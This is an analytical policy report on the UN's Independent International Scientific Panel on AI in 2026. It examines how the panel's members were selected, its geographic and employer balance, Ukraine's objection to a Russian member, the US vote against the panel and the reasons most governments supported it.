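The Panel has working practices, but it does not appear to have published formal rules of procedure. The United Kingdom has pressed for such rules since the day the members were appointed. According to the United Nations press summary of that February meeting, the UK delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to make those procedures public. When the UK asked in June whether the Panel would publish its methodology, neither co-chair answered that part of the question at the meeting.

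The menu on the Panel's website has entries for its report, members, timeline, FAQ and resources, but none for rules. The fullest public account of how the Panel works is still the one Bengio and Ressa gave in June. It describes how the members wrote one report under great time pressure, and does not commit them to writing the next one the same way.

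## How the 40 members were chosen and who they are

The Panel has published no formal rules of procedure, so its reports depend heavily on its members' judgement. The UN found the members in less than five months, through an open call, a review by three UN bodies and a list that Guterres sent to the General Assembly.

### The open call and the review

The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It asked for an online form and a CV of no more than three pages, in English, and offered no pay. Candidates could come from AI research, from fields that apply AI, such as health or transport, or from work on its consequences, such as ethics, public policy and international law. They did not need their government's support, whereas the IPCC picks its authors from nominees of governments and observer organisations.

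An unpaid post suits people whose employers will give them time for it. Universities and large companies can usually do that more easily than small charities, so the terms of the call may have shaped the Panel by affecting who applied.

According to the panel's FAQ, there were over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. Speakers for the European Union and Spain put the number at 2,700 at the February meeting. On either count, about 1.5% of applicants got a seat.

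The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and ODET reviewed the applications. All three are UN bodies, so the review was not independent of the UN, though Guterres called it an "independent review". The three bodies now also provide staff for the Panel's secretariat.

The main criteria were outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of gender and geography. The Secretary-General also had to take into account candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. The call did not rank these aims, which can conflict. For example, the applicant with the longest publication record may come from a country that already has two stronger candidates.

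On 4 February 2026 Guterres presented the 40 names to journalists, and none of the questions he took were about how he had chosen them (UN transcript, *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). His technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the secretariat, said that the UN had picked the experts for their globally recognised expertise, and that geography and gender had also played a part (UN News, *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*, 2026). Governments then had eight days to look at the list before the General Assembly appointed everyone on it.

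### What the UN did not publish

The UN published the criteria and the total number of applications, but no scores or shortlist, and it did not explain how much a government's nomination counted. It does not appear to have said which members had been nominated by governments. Two cases are public only because delegates mentioned them in the February debate. According to the UN transcript, Mexico's delegate said that Carlos Coello Coello, a computer scientist, had been a candidate with his government's support, and Ukraine's delegate said that Russia had nominated its own expert.

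Developing countries have the most reason to want this information. Without it, they cannot check whether Guterres honoured the "due consideration" clause, one of the few things they won in the negotiations over who would choose the members.

Some secrecy is normal in recruitment, since unsuccessful applicants may not want their colleagues to know they applied. But the UN could, without naming anyone, publish how many applicants came from each region, how many were women and how many had government backing. Outsiders could then tell whether, for example, Africa has eight members because few Africans applied or because few of those who did were chosen.

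The American delegate complained that the selection had happened "behind closed doors". That fairly describes the three months after the deadline, but not the call for candidates. Spain's delegate praised a "rigorous selection process" and Mexico's spoke of "reflection and diligence", but neither was neutral, since Spain had helped write the rules and Mexico's candidate had just won a seat.

### The members and their employers

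The UN's *Panel Members* page has a short biography of each expert. The table sorts the members by the UN's five regional groups and gives each member's nationality and main post. The page doesn't list an employer for Haitao Song, so his post comes from an Associated Press report on WTOP, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), which lists him as a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute.

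| Member | Nationality | Main post | Country of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **African Group** | | | |
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft | Kenya |
| Tegawendé Bissyandé | Burkina Faso | University of Luxembourg | Luxembourg |
| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | Princeton University | United States |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | Cabo Verde | CoastGIS | Not stated |
| Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | ETH Zürich | Switzerland |
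| Vukosi Marivate | South Africa | University of Pretoria | South Africa |
| Joyce Nakatumba Nabende | Uganda | Makerere University | Uganda |
| Rita Orji | Nigeria | Dalhousie University | Canada |
| **Asia-Pacific Group** | | | |
| Tuka Alhanai | United Arab Emirates | New York University Abu Dhabi | United Arab Emirates |
| Hoda Heidari | Iran | Carnegie Mellon University | United States |
| Juho Kim | South Korea | KAIST | South Korea |
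| Bilal Mateen | Pakistan | PATH | Not stated |
| Yutaka Matsuo | Japan | University of Tokyo | Japan |
| Balaraman Ravindran | India | IIT Madras | India |
| Maria Ressa | Philippines | Rappler; Columbia University | Philippines, United States |
| Haitao Song | China | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | China |
| Leslie Teo | Singapore | AI Singapore | Singapore |
| Jian Wang | China | Zhejiang Lab | China |
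| **Eastern European Group** | | | |
| Aleksandra Korolova | Latvia | Princeton University | United States |
| Andrei Neznamov | Russia | Sberbank | Russia |
| Piotr Sankowski | Poland | University of Warsaw | Poland |
| **Latin American and Caribbean Group** | | | |
| Loreto Bravo | Chile | Universidad del Desarrollo | Chile |
| Carlos Coello Coello | Mexico | Not stated | Mexico |
| Teresa Ludermir | Brazil | Federal University of Pernambuco | Brazil |
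| Alvitta Ottley | Saint Kitts and Nevis | Washington University in St. Louis | United States |
| **Western European and Others Group** | | | |
| Joëlle Barral | France | Google DeepMind | France |
| Yoshua Bengio | Canada | Université de Montréal | Canada |
| Mark Coeckelbergh | Belgium | University of Vienna | Austria |
| Melahat Bilge Demirköz | Türkiye | Middle East Technical University | Türkiye |
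| Anna Korhonen | Finland | University of Cambridge | United Kingdom |
| Vipin Kumar | United States | University of Minnesota | United States |
| Sonia Livingstone | United Kingdom | London School of Economics | United Kingdom |
| Qinghua Lu | Australia | CSIRO | Australia |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Meta | Not stated |
| Román Orús | Spain | Multiverse Computing | Spain |
| Martha Palmer | United States | University of Colorado (retired) | United States |
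| Johanna Pirker | Austria | Technical University of Munich; Graz University of Technology | Germany, Austria |
| Lior Rokach | Israel | Ben-Gurion University | Israel |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce; Stanford University | United States |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Germany | Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems; ETH Zürich | Germany, Switzerland |

Academics hold 28 of the 40 seats, counting Coello Coello, whose biography describes his research but not his workplace. Seven members work mainly for companies, and three work for public research organisations (Australia's national science agency CSIRO, AI Singapore and Zhejiang Lab). The other two are Mateen, chief AI officer at the health charity PATH, and Ressa, who co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler.

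Four of the seven company employees work for large American technology firms, as Tony Oweke noted in his Council on Foreign Relations article. Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind. Nickel is a research director at Meta, where his work includes alignment, or how to make advanced AI pursue the goals people intend. Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. Savarese is a professor at Stanford and chief scientist of Salesforce, which sells business software. No member lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer.

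The three remaining company employees are Neznamov of the Russian bank Sberbank, Orús, who co-founded the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing, and Dramé, who runs CoastGIS and advises governments. Several of the academics also have business interests, many of which a count of salaries alone would miss. Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, Sankowski co-founded MIM Solutions, and Alhanai is a founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm. Wang, now at Zhejiang Lab, founded Alibaba's cloud computing business.

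Most members are computer scientists. The biographies also include two physicists, a philosopher, a physician, a journalist and a specialist in children's rights. Economics is thinly covered for a body that has to assess what AI will do to jobs and growth. Only Teo's biography mentions it. He was chief economist of GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, before moving into AI products.

### Geographical balance by nationality

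The Panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States each have two members, the most that the resolution allows. The UN reported applicants from "more than 140 countries". If that figure is based on nationality, over 100 of those countries have no member.

The next table compares the regional groups. The third column shows how many of the 40 seats each group would have if seats were proportional to its number of states. The United States and Türkiye count in the Western group, as they do in UN elections.

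| Regional group | UN member states | Proportional seats | Members by nationality | Members by place of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
| Eastern European | 23 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| Not stated | – | – | – | 3 |

By nationality, all five regional groups have members on the panel, but the Western group has more than twice its proportional share and the other four have less than theirs. The first draft of the resolution proposed a 40-member committee with eight seats for each group. Africa has eight members, and Latin America and the Caribbean have four.

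The limit of two members per country keeps the largest AI powers from dominating the Panel, but it does little to limit a bloc of smaller states. Ten members are EU nationals, compared with eight members from Africa. Euronews (2026) counted 12 European members, including those from Russia and Türkiye, but it omitted Livingstone, who is British, so the total by that definition is 13.

Developing countries still did better than the regional figures suggest. Nationals of Group of 77 countries and China hold 19 of the 40 seats. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for that bloc in February, acknowledged Guterres's effort to ensure "broad geographical representation". There is also a reasonable case against strict proportionality, because expertise was the first criterion and AI research is concentrated in a few countries.

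### Geographical balance by place of work

At least 11 members work outside the country the UN lists them under. Four of them work elsewhere in their own regional group, including Korhonen, a Finn at Cambridge, and Tadesse, an Ethiopian in Kenya. The other seven come from Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe or the Caribbean and work in Western Europe or North America.

If those seven are counted by where they work, the Western group rises from 15 members to at least 21, a majority of the Panel. The African group falls from eight to three, or four if Dramé works in Africa. One of the three, Tadesse, works for Microsoft, so Marivate in Pretoria and Nabende in Kampala are the only members with a main post at an African university.

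Two members are American by nationality, but seven work in the United States. Heidari is listed under Iran, Dieng under Senegal, Korolova under Latvia and Ottley under Saint Kitts and Nevis, but all four teach at American universities. Savarese, an Italian, works at Salesforce and Stanford. Including Ressa, who is also a professor at Columbia, would bring the total to eight. Even without Ressa, American universities and technology companies employ 11 members, more than a quarter of the Panel, including Alhanai, who works at New York University's campus in Abu Dhabi. None of the four technology company employees is listed as American, so their seats do not count towards the American limit.

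The resolution's limit of two members per affiliation applies to each university separately. Princeton (Dieng and Korolova) and ETH Zürich (El-Assady and Schölkopf) have both reached it. No member of the Panel is a Swiss national.

Six of the seven members who moved to the Western group are women, and those six make up nearly a third of the women on the Panel. The reviewers may have found it easier to balance both gender and geography by choosing women who had built careers at well-known Western universities, but this is a guess without figures on the applicants.

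Which count matters more depends on the purpose of geographical balance. If the aim is for many governments to see the Panel as partly theirs, nationality is a sensible measure. Some organisations do treat members as representing countries. ELLIS (2026), a network of European AI researchers, described Korhonen as "representing Finland" and El-Assady as "representing Egypt", and IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, referred to the "countries represented". Formally, though, members serve in a personal capacity and don't represent anyone.

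Where people live and work matters more if the aim is to bring in knowledge of how AI works in places with few computers, unreliable electricity or languages that AI models handle badly. A lecturer in Kampala sees those conditions every day, while a professor at Princeton may know them well from childhood, family or research but also depends on American funding and works among American colleagues.

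Neither measure is precise. Bissyandé is a professor in Luxembourg, but he co-founded an AI centre at Joseph Ki-Zerbo University in Burkina Faso and probably knows more about research there than you would expect from his workplace. The biographies list only one nationality per person, so they would not show a second. Requiring members to live in their home countries would exclude many leading scientists from poorer countries, who often left because the jobs and equipment were elsewhere.

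The Panel is "geographically diverse", as Guterres described it, by both nationality and place of work, but it is harder to call it balanced. Western countries have far more seats by nationality than their number would justify, and more than half the seats by place of work.

### Ukraine's objection to Andrei Neznamov

Andrei Neznamov of Russia was the only member to whom a government objected individually in the February debate. He is managing director of "human-centric AI" at Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which is majority state-owned and develops its own AI. According to his UN biography, he also leads research on AI governance at the AI Research Institute and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

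Ukraine's delegate said that Russia's nominee had close links with Russian state institutions and was one of the managers of a division at a leading state-owned bank. The delegate said this raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest" that might affect his impartiality or independence. The delegate named neither Neznamov nor the bank, but Neznamov is the Panel's only Russian member. The United Nations press summary overstated his role by describing him as managing the bank itself.

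Ukraine had supported the Panel during the negotiations and repeated that support in February. It had also joined the EU statement that praised the "high-level and balanced panel", but said it had abstained because of this one appointment. The delegate presented the objection as a matter of standards for UN expert bodies and did not mention Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

Russia did not speak at the meeting, and neither its government nor Neznamov appears to have answered the objection elsewhere. The closest thing to a reply is Guterres's earlier assurance, given when he presented the list, that all members would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution". That sets a standard for members but does not address whether a manager at a state-owned bank can meet it in practice.

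The open call did not bar Neznamov, the Russian member. It excluded employees of the UN system, but not government officials or employees of state companies. Several other members also have close links with governments, so a rule against such links would have excluded them too. Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, Lu works for Australia's national science agency, and Teo leads the development of a large language model at AI Singapore, a national programme. According to his biography, Song has linked technical innovation to "high-level policy-making".

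Neznamov's case is still harder than most, because he has both a commercial and a state interest in the Panel's subject. Sberbank would gain from findings that favoured its approach to AI, and the Russian state owns most of Sberbank. His field is AI governance, where conclusions depend more on judgement than they do in measuring computing speed, for example. However, Ukraine gave no example of biased work by him, and one member of the 40 cannot block or dictate a report. But because members' disclosures of interests need not be public, Ukraine has no way to find out whether the Panel has dealt with its concern.

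### The election of the co-chairs

The members held their first meeting online on 3 March 2026. Guterres had already met some of them at the AI Impact Summit in India in February, as he told them in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The Panel does not appear to have published the names of any other candidates or the vote count.

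The panel must have one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio, a Canadian, and Ressa, a Filipino, meet this requirement by nationality. Both have posts in North America, Bengio in Montréal and Ressa at Columbia in New York. Ressa also works at Rappler.

Their backgrounds are very different. Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science, and is the most cited researcher in the field. He founded Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so he now helps lead both of the main international assessments of AI. Ressa shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize for defending freedom of expression, and has campaigned against online disinformation. The panel, made up mostly of computer scientists, elected her to one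 of its two leading posts even though she comes from outside the field.

The membership seems to have been stable since then. When the Panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, it still described itself as a group of 40 and named Bengio as co-chair. Neither the Panel nor the UN appears to have announced a resignation or replacement.

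## Why the United States opposed the Panel

On 12 February 2026, the United States voted against the list, which included two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer. Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the American mission to the UN, complained about how Guterres had drawn up the list, but most of her statement was about the UN's role in AI. She did not criticise any member by name.

### What Lovelace told the Assembly

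According to the UN press summary, Lovelace spoke "with sovereignty in mind" and registered a "strong objection" to establishing the Panel "as currently constituted". She called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to focus on its "core missions" of international peace and security, human rights and humanitarian assistance. She said it should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition this century.

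The Associated Press report in Newsday also quotes her as saying that AI governance is "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She said the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that "authoritarian regimes" might influence.

Her case comes down to four claims:

1. AI is outside the UN's mandate and competence.
2. The Panel's work is a form of regulation, or will lead to regulation.
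3. Authoritarian governments could use international bodies to influence how the world governs AI.
4. International rules would hold back technologies on which American power depends.

Most of the argument depends on the claim about regulation. If the Panel only informs governments, it has no authority that an authoritarian state could capture and no way to slow companies down.

The phrase "as currently constituted" suggests that Washington might accept a different panel, but Lovelace is not reported to have described one. The 40 names were new, but the Panel's terms had not changed since August 2025, when the United States let the founding resolution pass. Taken literally, the phrase fits her complaint about the selection better than the charge of overreach, which would have applied equally in August.

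### From sponsor to opponent

The United States had itself led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024. Sullivan (2024), in *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, said the Biden administration had gone to the Assembly for "a truly global conversation" and had negotiated for nearly four months. In December 2024 the United States held a meeting on AI as a signature event of its Security Council presidency that month, according to the United Nations page for the meeting.

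The Trump administration reversed this approach in 2025. In February, it declined to sign a non-binding declaration at the Paris AI summit, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* (2025). In July, it published its national strategy, the AI Action Plan. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes the administration's criticism in the plan that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague "codes of conduct", or had come under the influence of Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The administration wrote that it preferred cooperation among "likeminded nations", and Lovelace repeated that sentence almost word for word in February 2026.

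The plan came out a month before the Assembly created the Panel, so the United States already distrusted international work on AI when it joined the consensus. The same morning, the United States forced a vote on a text on the Commonwealth of Independent States. Its delegate said that such texts distracted the UN from its "core mission" of peace and security, according to the United Nations summary. Lovelace's appeal to core missions therefore applied a general American argument about the UN to AI.

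American statements became harsher in September 2025. The United States did not attend the Global Dialogue's launch in New York, although Microsoft and Meta took part. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that his country "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI, as Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reported. In October, the United States (2025) called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" in a statement on AI and international security.

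Other American statements that autumn were milder. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that the White House would develop an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could play "a constructive role". The State Department said it would "vigorously advocate" in international bodies for approaches to AI governance that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported both statements. These statements are compatible with Kratsios's position only if "global governance" means control by an international body rather than all international cooperation.

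The administration also accepted a UN process on the security of information technology, a closely related subject. In its *Explanation of vote* to the Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States said it was "pleased to join consensus" on a resolution on the subject, provided that the new permanent forum did not add exorbitant costs. Governments run that forum and decide by consensus, so the United States can block any result it dislikes, which it cannot do with the Panel.

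On 7 January 2026, five weeks before the vote on the Panel, Trump signed a memorandum ordering American withdrawal from 66 international organisations. They included the IPCC and IPBES, its counterpart for biodiversity, which are the two best-known bodies of the kind on which the Panel is modelled. In July 2025 the administration had announced that it would leave UNESCO, one of the three UN bodies that reviewed the Panel's candidates. None of these withdrawals was about AI, but after them an American vote for a new UN scientific panel would have been surprising.

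### Is AI outside the UN's mandate?

The UN Charter gives little support to the claim of overreach if "competence" means legal authority. Article 13 requires the General Assembly to "initiate studies and make recommendations" to promote cooperation in the economic, social, cultural, educational and health fields, and to help realise human rights. The Panel's subjects, such as AI's effects on jobs, schools and medicine, fall well within these areas. Lovelace's account of the UN's core missions leaves out economic and social cooperation, which the Charter names among the UN's purposes.

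Washington could make a better legal argument from Article 2(7), which bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state. How a country regulates its own AI companies is arguably such a matter. But publishing an assessment of research is at most a very weak form of intervention, and UN bodies have long reported on health, education and human rights inside countries. AI systems also cross borders, so a flaw in an American model can affect users in Kenya or Brazil.

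US support for the General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI makes the legal claim harder to sustain. If AI was within the Assembly's competence then, it remained so after a change of president. The new administration could still decide that using the Assembly had been a mistake, and the 2024 resolution set out principles without creating a lasting body. The overreach claim is therefore more a judgement about how the UN should use its powers than a claim about the limits of those powers.

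It is more reasonable as a political judgement. The UN is short of money, its agencies already compete for work on AI, and each new body takes time from small diplomatic missions. The Panel is cheap, though, since its members are unpaid and the resolution gave it no new budget. Two of its seven working groups also deal with human rights and security, which are on Lovelace's own list. However, the resolution excludes military AI from the Panel's work, and this is the part of the subject closest to the UN's mission of peace and security.

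### Is a review of research regulation?

The Panel cannot regulate anything, and its terms require it to be non-prescriptive, so Lovelace's phrase "regulate or stifle" misdescribes its powers. The European Union, which has its own strict AI law, said at the Assembly's June 2026 meeting with the co-chairs that the Panel "is not a regulatory body", according to the UN transcript.

The American concern is stronger as a prediction. Several supporters spoke of the Panel as part of a larger effort to govern AI. On the day of the vote, Spain's delegate said that AI "demands governance frameworks that no State can build by itself", and Uruguay's delegate recalled the Group of 77's call for "comprehensive international frameworks". In June, China said it supported "a leading role" for the UN in global AI governance and hoped the Panel's report would contain practical and actionable recommendations.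 South Korea wanted the Panel to establish exactly where there was a case for global governance.

Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, gave sceptics another reason for doubt. She told governments that "the window to act is open" and that the Panel was asking them to act. She also said "we recommend, but you must create and implement policies", minutes after Yoshua Bengio had said that the Panel makes no recommendations. She probably did not mean to claim a larger role for the Panel, since she had just described policy as the governments' job, and the automatic transcript may not record her words exactly. An American official could still ask how long the Panel will stay neutral when one of its leaders calls for action and much of its audience wants rules.

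The best answer to this concern is that governments would decide for themselves how to respond to the Panel's findings. If the Panel reported strong evidence that chatbots harm some children, a government could respond with a law, a public information campaign or nothing. The Assembly could at most recommend one of these, and the United States could vote against the recommendation and ignore it if it passed.

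The National Taxpayers Union, an American group that favours small government, has taken a position between the two sides. In *How the UN Can Play a Constructive but Limited Role*, it accepts a panel that informs governments without trying to dictate outcomes, and would even let the panel set out policy options. It also wants the panel to publish scientific disagreements rather than a majority view. The Panel's terms largely meet the first condition, but its July report only partly meets the second.

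### What climate assessments suggest

Climate policy is the best test of whether non-binding assessments can lead to binding rules. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments signed the UN climate convention two years later. In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by around 2050, which many governments then adopted as a target. In his Council on Foreign Relations article, Tony Oweke cites climate and biodiversity as evidence that scientific panels can galvanise "collective action". He means this as praise, but the United States fears that effect.

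International assessments have shaped American rules even without a treaty. In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency relied partly on IPCC reports when it found that greenhouse gases endanger public health. That finding became the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars and power plants. The Trump administration revoked the finding in February 2026, the same month as the vote on the Panel.

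The climate record also shows that governments can reject international agreements. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission limits for rich countries, and it has twice left the Paris Agreement. The agency's 2009 finding also drew on American research and followed a Supreme Court ruling. IPCC reports made it harder to argue that the science was too uncertain to justify rules, but they did not determine what the rules should be.

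The Panel could have a similar influence on AI, though perhaps a weaker one, because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. Its findings could also help governments that want fewer rules, for example by showing little evidence for a feared harm. South Korea's delegate said in June that AI governance must be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven", which is close to what American officials say they want.

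The United States would seem to have more reason to engage with the Panel if it is likely to influence other countries' rules, because those rules will affect American companies abroad. An American official could reasonably answer that engagement would lend the Panel authority and gain Washington little, since governments cannot change its findings. But staying silent leaves it to other governments to suggest what the Panel should study.

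### Authoritarian influence and the American lead

Some evidence supports the worry about authoritarian governments. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, which compares the American and Chinese AI plans, argues that China uses UN forums to steer AI governance towards state control while presenting itself as a voice for developing countries. China describes its approach with the word "sovereignty", which Lovelace used for the opposite purpose. Both governments want to decide for themselves how to handle AI at home.

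The danger is smaller in the Panel than in many UN bodies. The Action Plan's example concerns technical standards, which the Panel does not set. Chinese and Russian nationals hold three of the 40 seats and have no veto. A government could still try to influence a member privately.

American interests explain the vote at least as well as the legal argument does. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings commentary (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), cites Panel figures showing that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Common rules would therefore burden American companies most. The United States also needs the Panel's information less than most countries do, because a federal centre has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before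 release. Few other governments have comparable access.

The administration also avoids binding rules at home. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to their most advanced models before release, and it rules out mandatory licensing. The administration has thus applied much the same objection to its own regulators as to the UN, although a Panel report cannot delay a product the way a licensing requirement can.

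### Paraguay and Tunisia

Paraguay, the only other country to vote no, gave no reason on the record. It belongs to the Group of 77, which had endorsed the list that day. The most likely explanation is its close relationship with the United States. In October 2025 it was one of seven countries that voted against the Assembly's annual resolution on the American embargo of Cuba. But voting patterns are weak evidence of motive, and Paraguay may have had its own objection to the Panel.

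Other countries that often side with the United States did not join it. Israel aligned itself with the European Union's statement welcoming the Panel, and one of its nationals became a member. Argentina had disassociated itself from the founding resolution in 2025, but it neither voted against the list nor abstained.

Tunisia did not explain its abstention either, and nothing connects the abstention with Ukraine's objection to the Russian member. In June, Saudi Arabia welcomed the Panel's establishment on behalf of the Arab Group, which includes Tunisia, so Tunisia does not seem to have a settled policy of opposing the Panel.

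### American conduct after the vote

Eight days after the vote, Kratsios told an AI summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to an AFP report in the Daily Tribune (2026). He said that "bureaucracies and centralized control" would spoil the benefits of AI. He also named the Global Dialogue, which had not yet held its first session, among the forums that maintain "a general atmosphere of fear", according to the White House text of the speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026).

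By June the State Department sounded more open. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, remained "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, and said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed. The Panel assesses evidence on some of the same dangers, so the United States objects much more to the forum than to the subject.

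The United States has kept its distance from the Panel but has not boycotted the wider process. More than 30 delegations questioned the co-chairs on 19 June, and the United States was not among them. The Geneva session of the Dialogue in July drew delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, who spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and uses of the technology that preserve liberty. The US government does not appear to have responded publicly to the Panel's July report or September brief, although the brief concerns agents built by an American company.

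The United States has put more effort into groups of its own. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI, had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI-driven growth. Tanner and colleagues list Costa Rica, El Salvador and the European Union among the initiative's new partners. Costa Rica had helped lead the negotiations that created the Panel, and El Salvador co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue days later. These governments evidently see no conflict between joining an American initiative and supporting a UN one.

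### Direct talks with China

The United States has also dealt directly with China, its main rival in AI. In November 2024, under the Biden administration, the two countries reached an agreement on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed an official dialogue on military AI as a next step, but noted that the two governments disagreed about the UN's role. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), the major powers were beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks by July 2026.

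The United States can fear authoritarian influence at the UN and still talk to China directly without contradicting itself. Any agreement from those talks would need American consent, whereas a majority of other countries can outvote the United States at the UN. The two governments can also discuss military AI, which is outside the Panel's mandate.

But such talks do not replace the Panel's work. Other countries do not take part in them, and two governments bargaining in private are unlikely to publish a full account of the evidence. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (2026) argues that reducing AI's risks will take both bilateral and global cooperation. China has pursued both, making the 2024 agreement with Washington while supporting the Panel and setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. In July, 29 countries signed that organization's founding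 agreement.

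## Why 117 governments voted yes

Most of the governments that voted yes on 12 February 2026 never said why. The evidence comes from a few speeches that day, some on behalf of large groups, and from what governments told the Panel's co-chairs in June.

Two groups account for most of the Assembly. Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of about 134 countries. Cyprus spoke for the 27 members of the European Union and 15 other states, including Canada, Australia, the Republic of Korea and Israel. Ukraine, one of the 15, abstained, so this group cast at most 41 of the 117 yes votes. Only about 20 UN members belong to neither group, so Group of 77 countries must have cast at least about half of the yes votes.

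### The argument from equal information

When Guterres presented the list on 4 February, he argued for the Panel on the grounds that "no country can see the full picture alone". Delegates from poorer countries were more specific in June, according to the UN transcript. Uganda's delegate said that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. Morocco's said that governments had until then got their knowledge of AI from the companies that make it.

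Testing the most capable models, often called frontier AI, takes specialists, computing power and the developer's cooperation. Suppose a company tells a health ministry that its chatbot is safe for teenagers. A ministry without its own testers has to trust the company or do without the product. Diplomats have the same difficulty when they cannot judge another government's claim that a technology is dangerous or harmless. A shared assessment gives both sides the same text to argue from. As Guterres told the Panel's first meeting, it should help decision-makers "move from competing claims to shared facts".

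The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) examined seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles, a G7 ministers' statement and the Bletchley Declaration. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven. Nearly all of the 118 countries that had joined none were in three regions.

| UN regional group | Member states | In none of the seven initiatives | Share |
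|---|---|---|---|
| African | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern European | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western European and Others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The sample leaves out regional agreements and the UN's own texts on AI, including UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on ethics, so a country in the third column may still have been active on AI. Signing a declaration also does not enable a government to test a model. The figures mainly show a very large gap between regions in who helped write the early international texts.

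Guterres made a second argument in India later in February. "Without a common baseline, fragmentation wins," he said, according to Global Issues' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026). He meant that regions would adopt incompatible policies and technical standards, which would raise costs and weaken safety. Morocco's delegate said in June that more than 80 countries were already writing their own rules.

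In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026), Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, compares making AI policy today to regulating road safety without crash tests or an agreed definition of a car. She also draws a comparison with aviation. In 1944 governments set up the International Civil Aviation Organization, which replaced differing national rules with a single framework and contributed to a steep fall in accident rates. This comparison fits the Panel less well because the Panel, unlike that organization, cannot set standards.

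Spain and Costa Rica, which had led the negotiations on the Panel, argued for more than equal access to information. Spain's delegate, speaking for both in February, said that AI makes countries depend on one another and quoted his prime minister as saying, "AI may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable." In June, Costa Rica's delegate said that Latin America and the Caribbean must not become "mere users, markets, data sources, or testing grounds" for other regions' technology. A government can be better informed about AI and still be in that position, so Costa Rica was also asking for a part in developing and regulating it.

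The Panel can do more to equalize information among governments than between governments and AI companies, because companies keep many of their test results to themselves and the Panel cannot demand them. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI had wanted to narrow the gap between the companies with expensive AI laboratories and everyone else, partly by having those companies share information, but Resolution 79/325 does not require them to.

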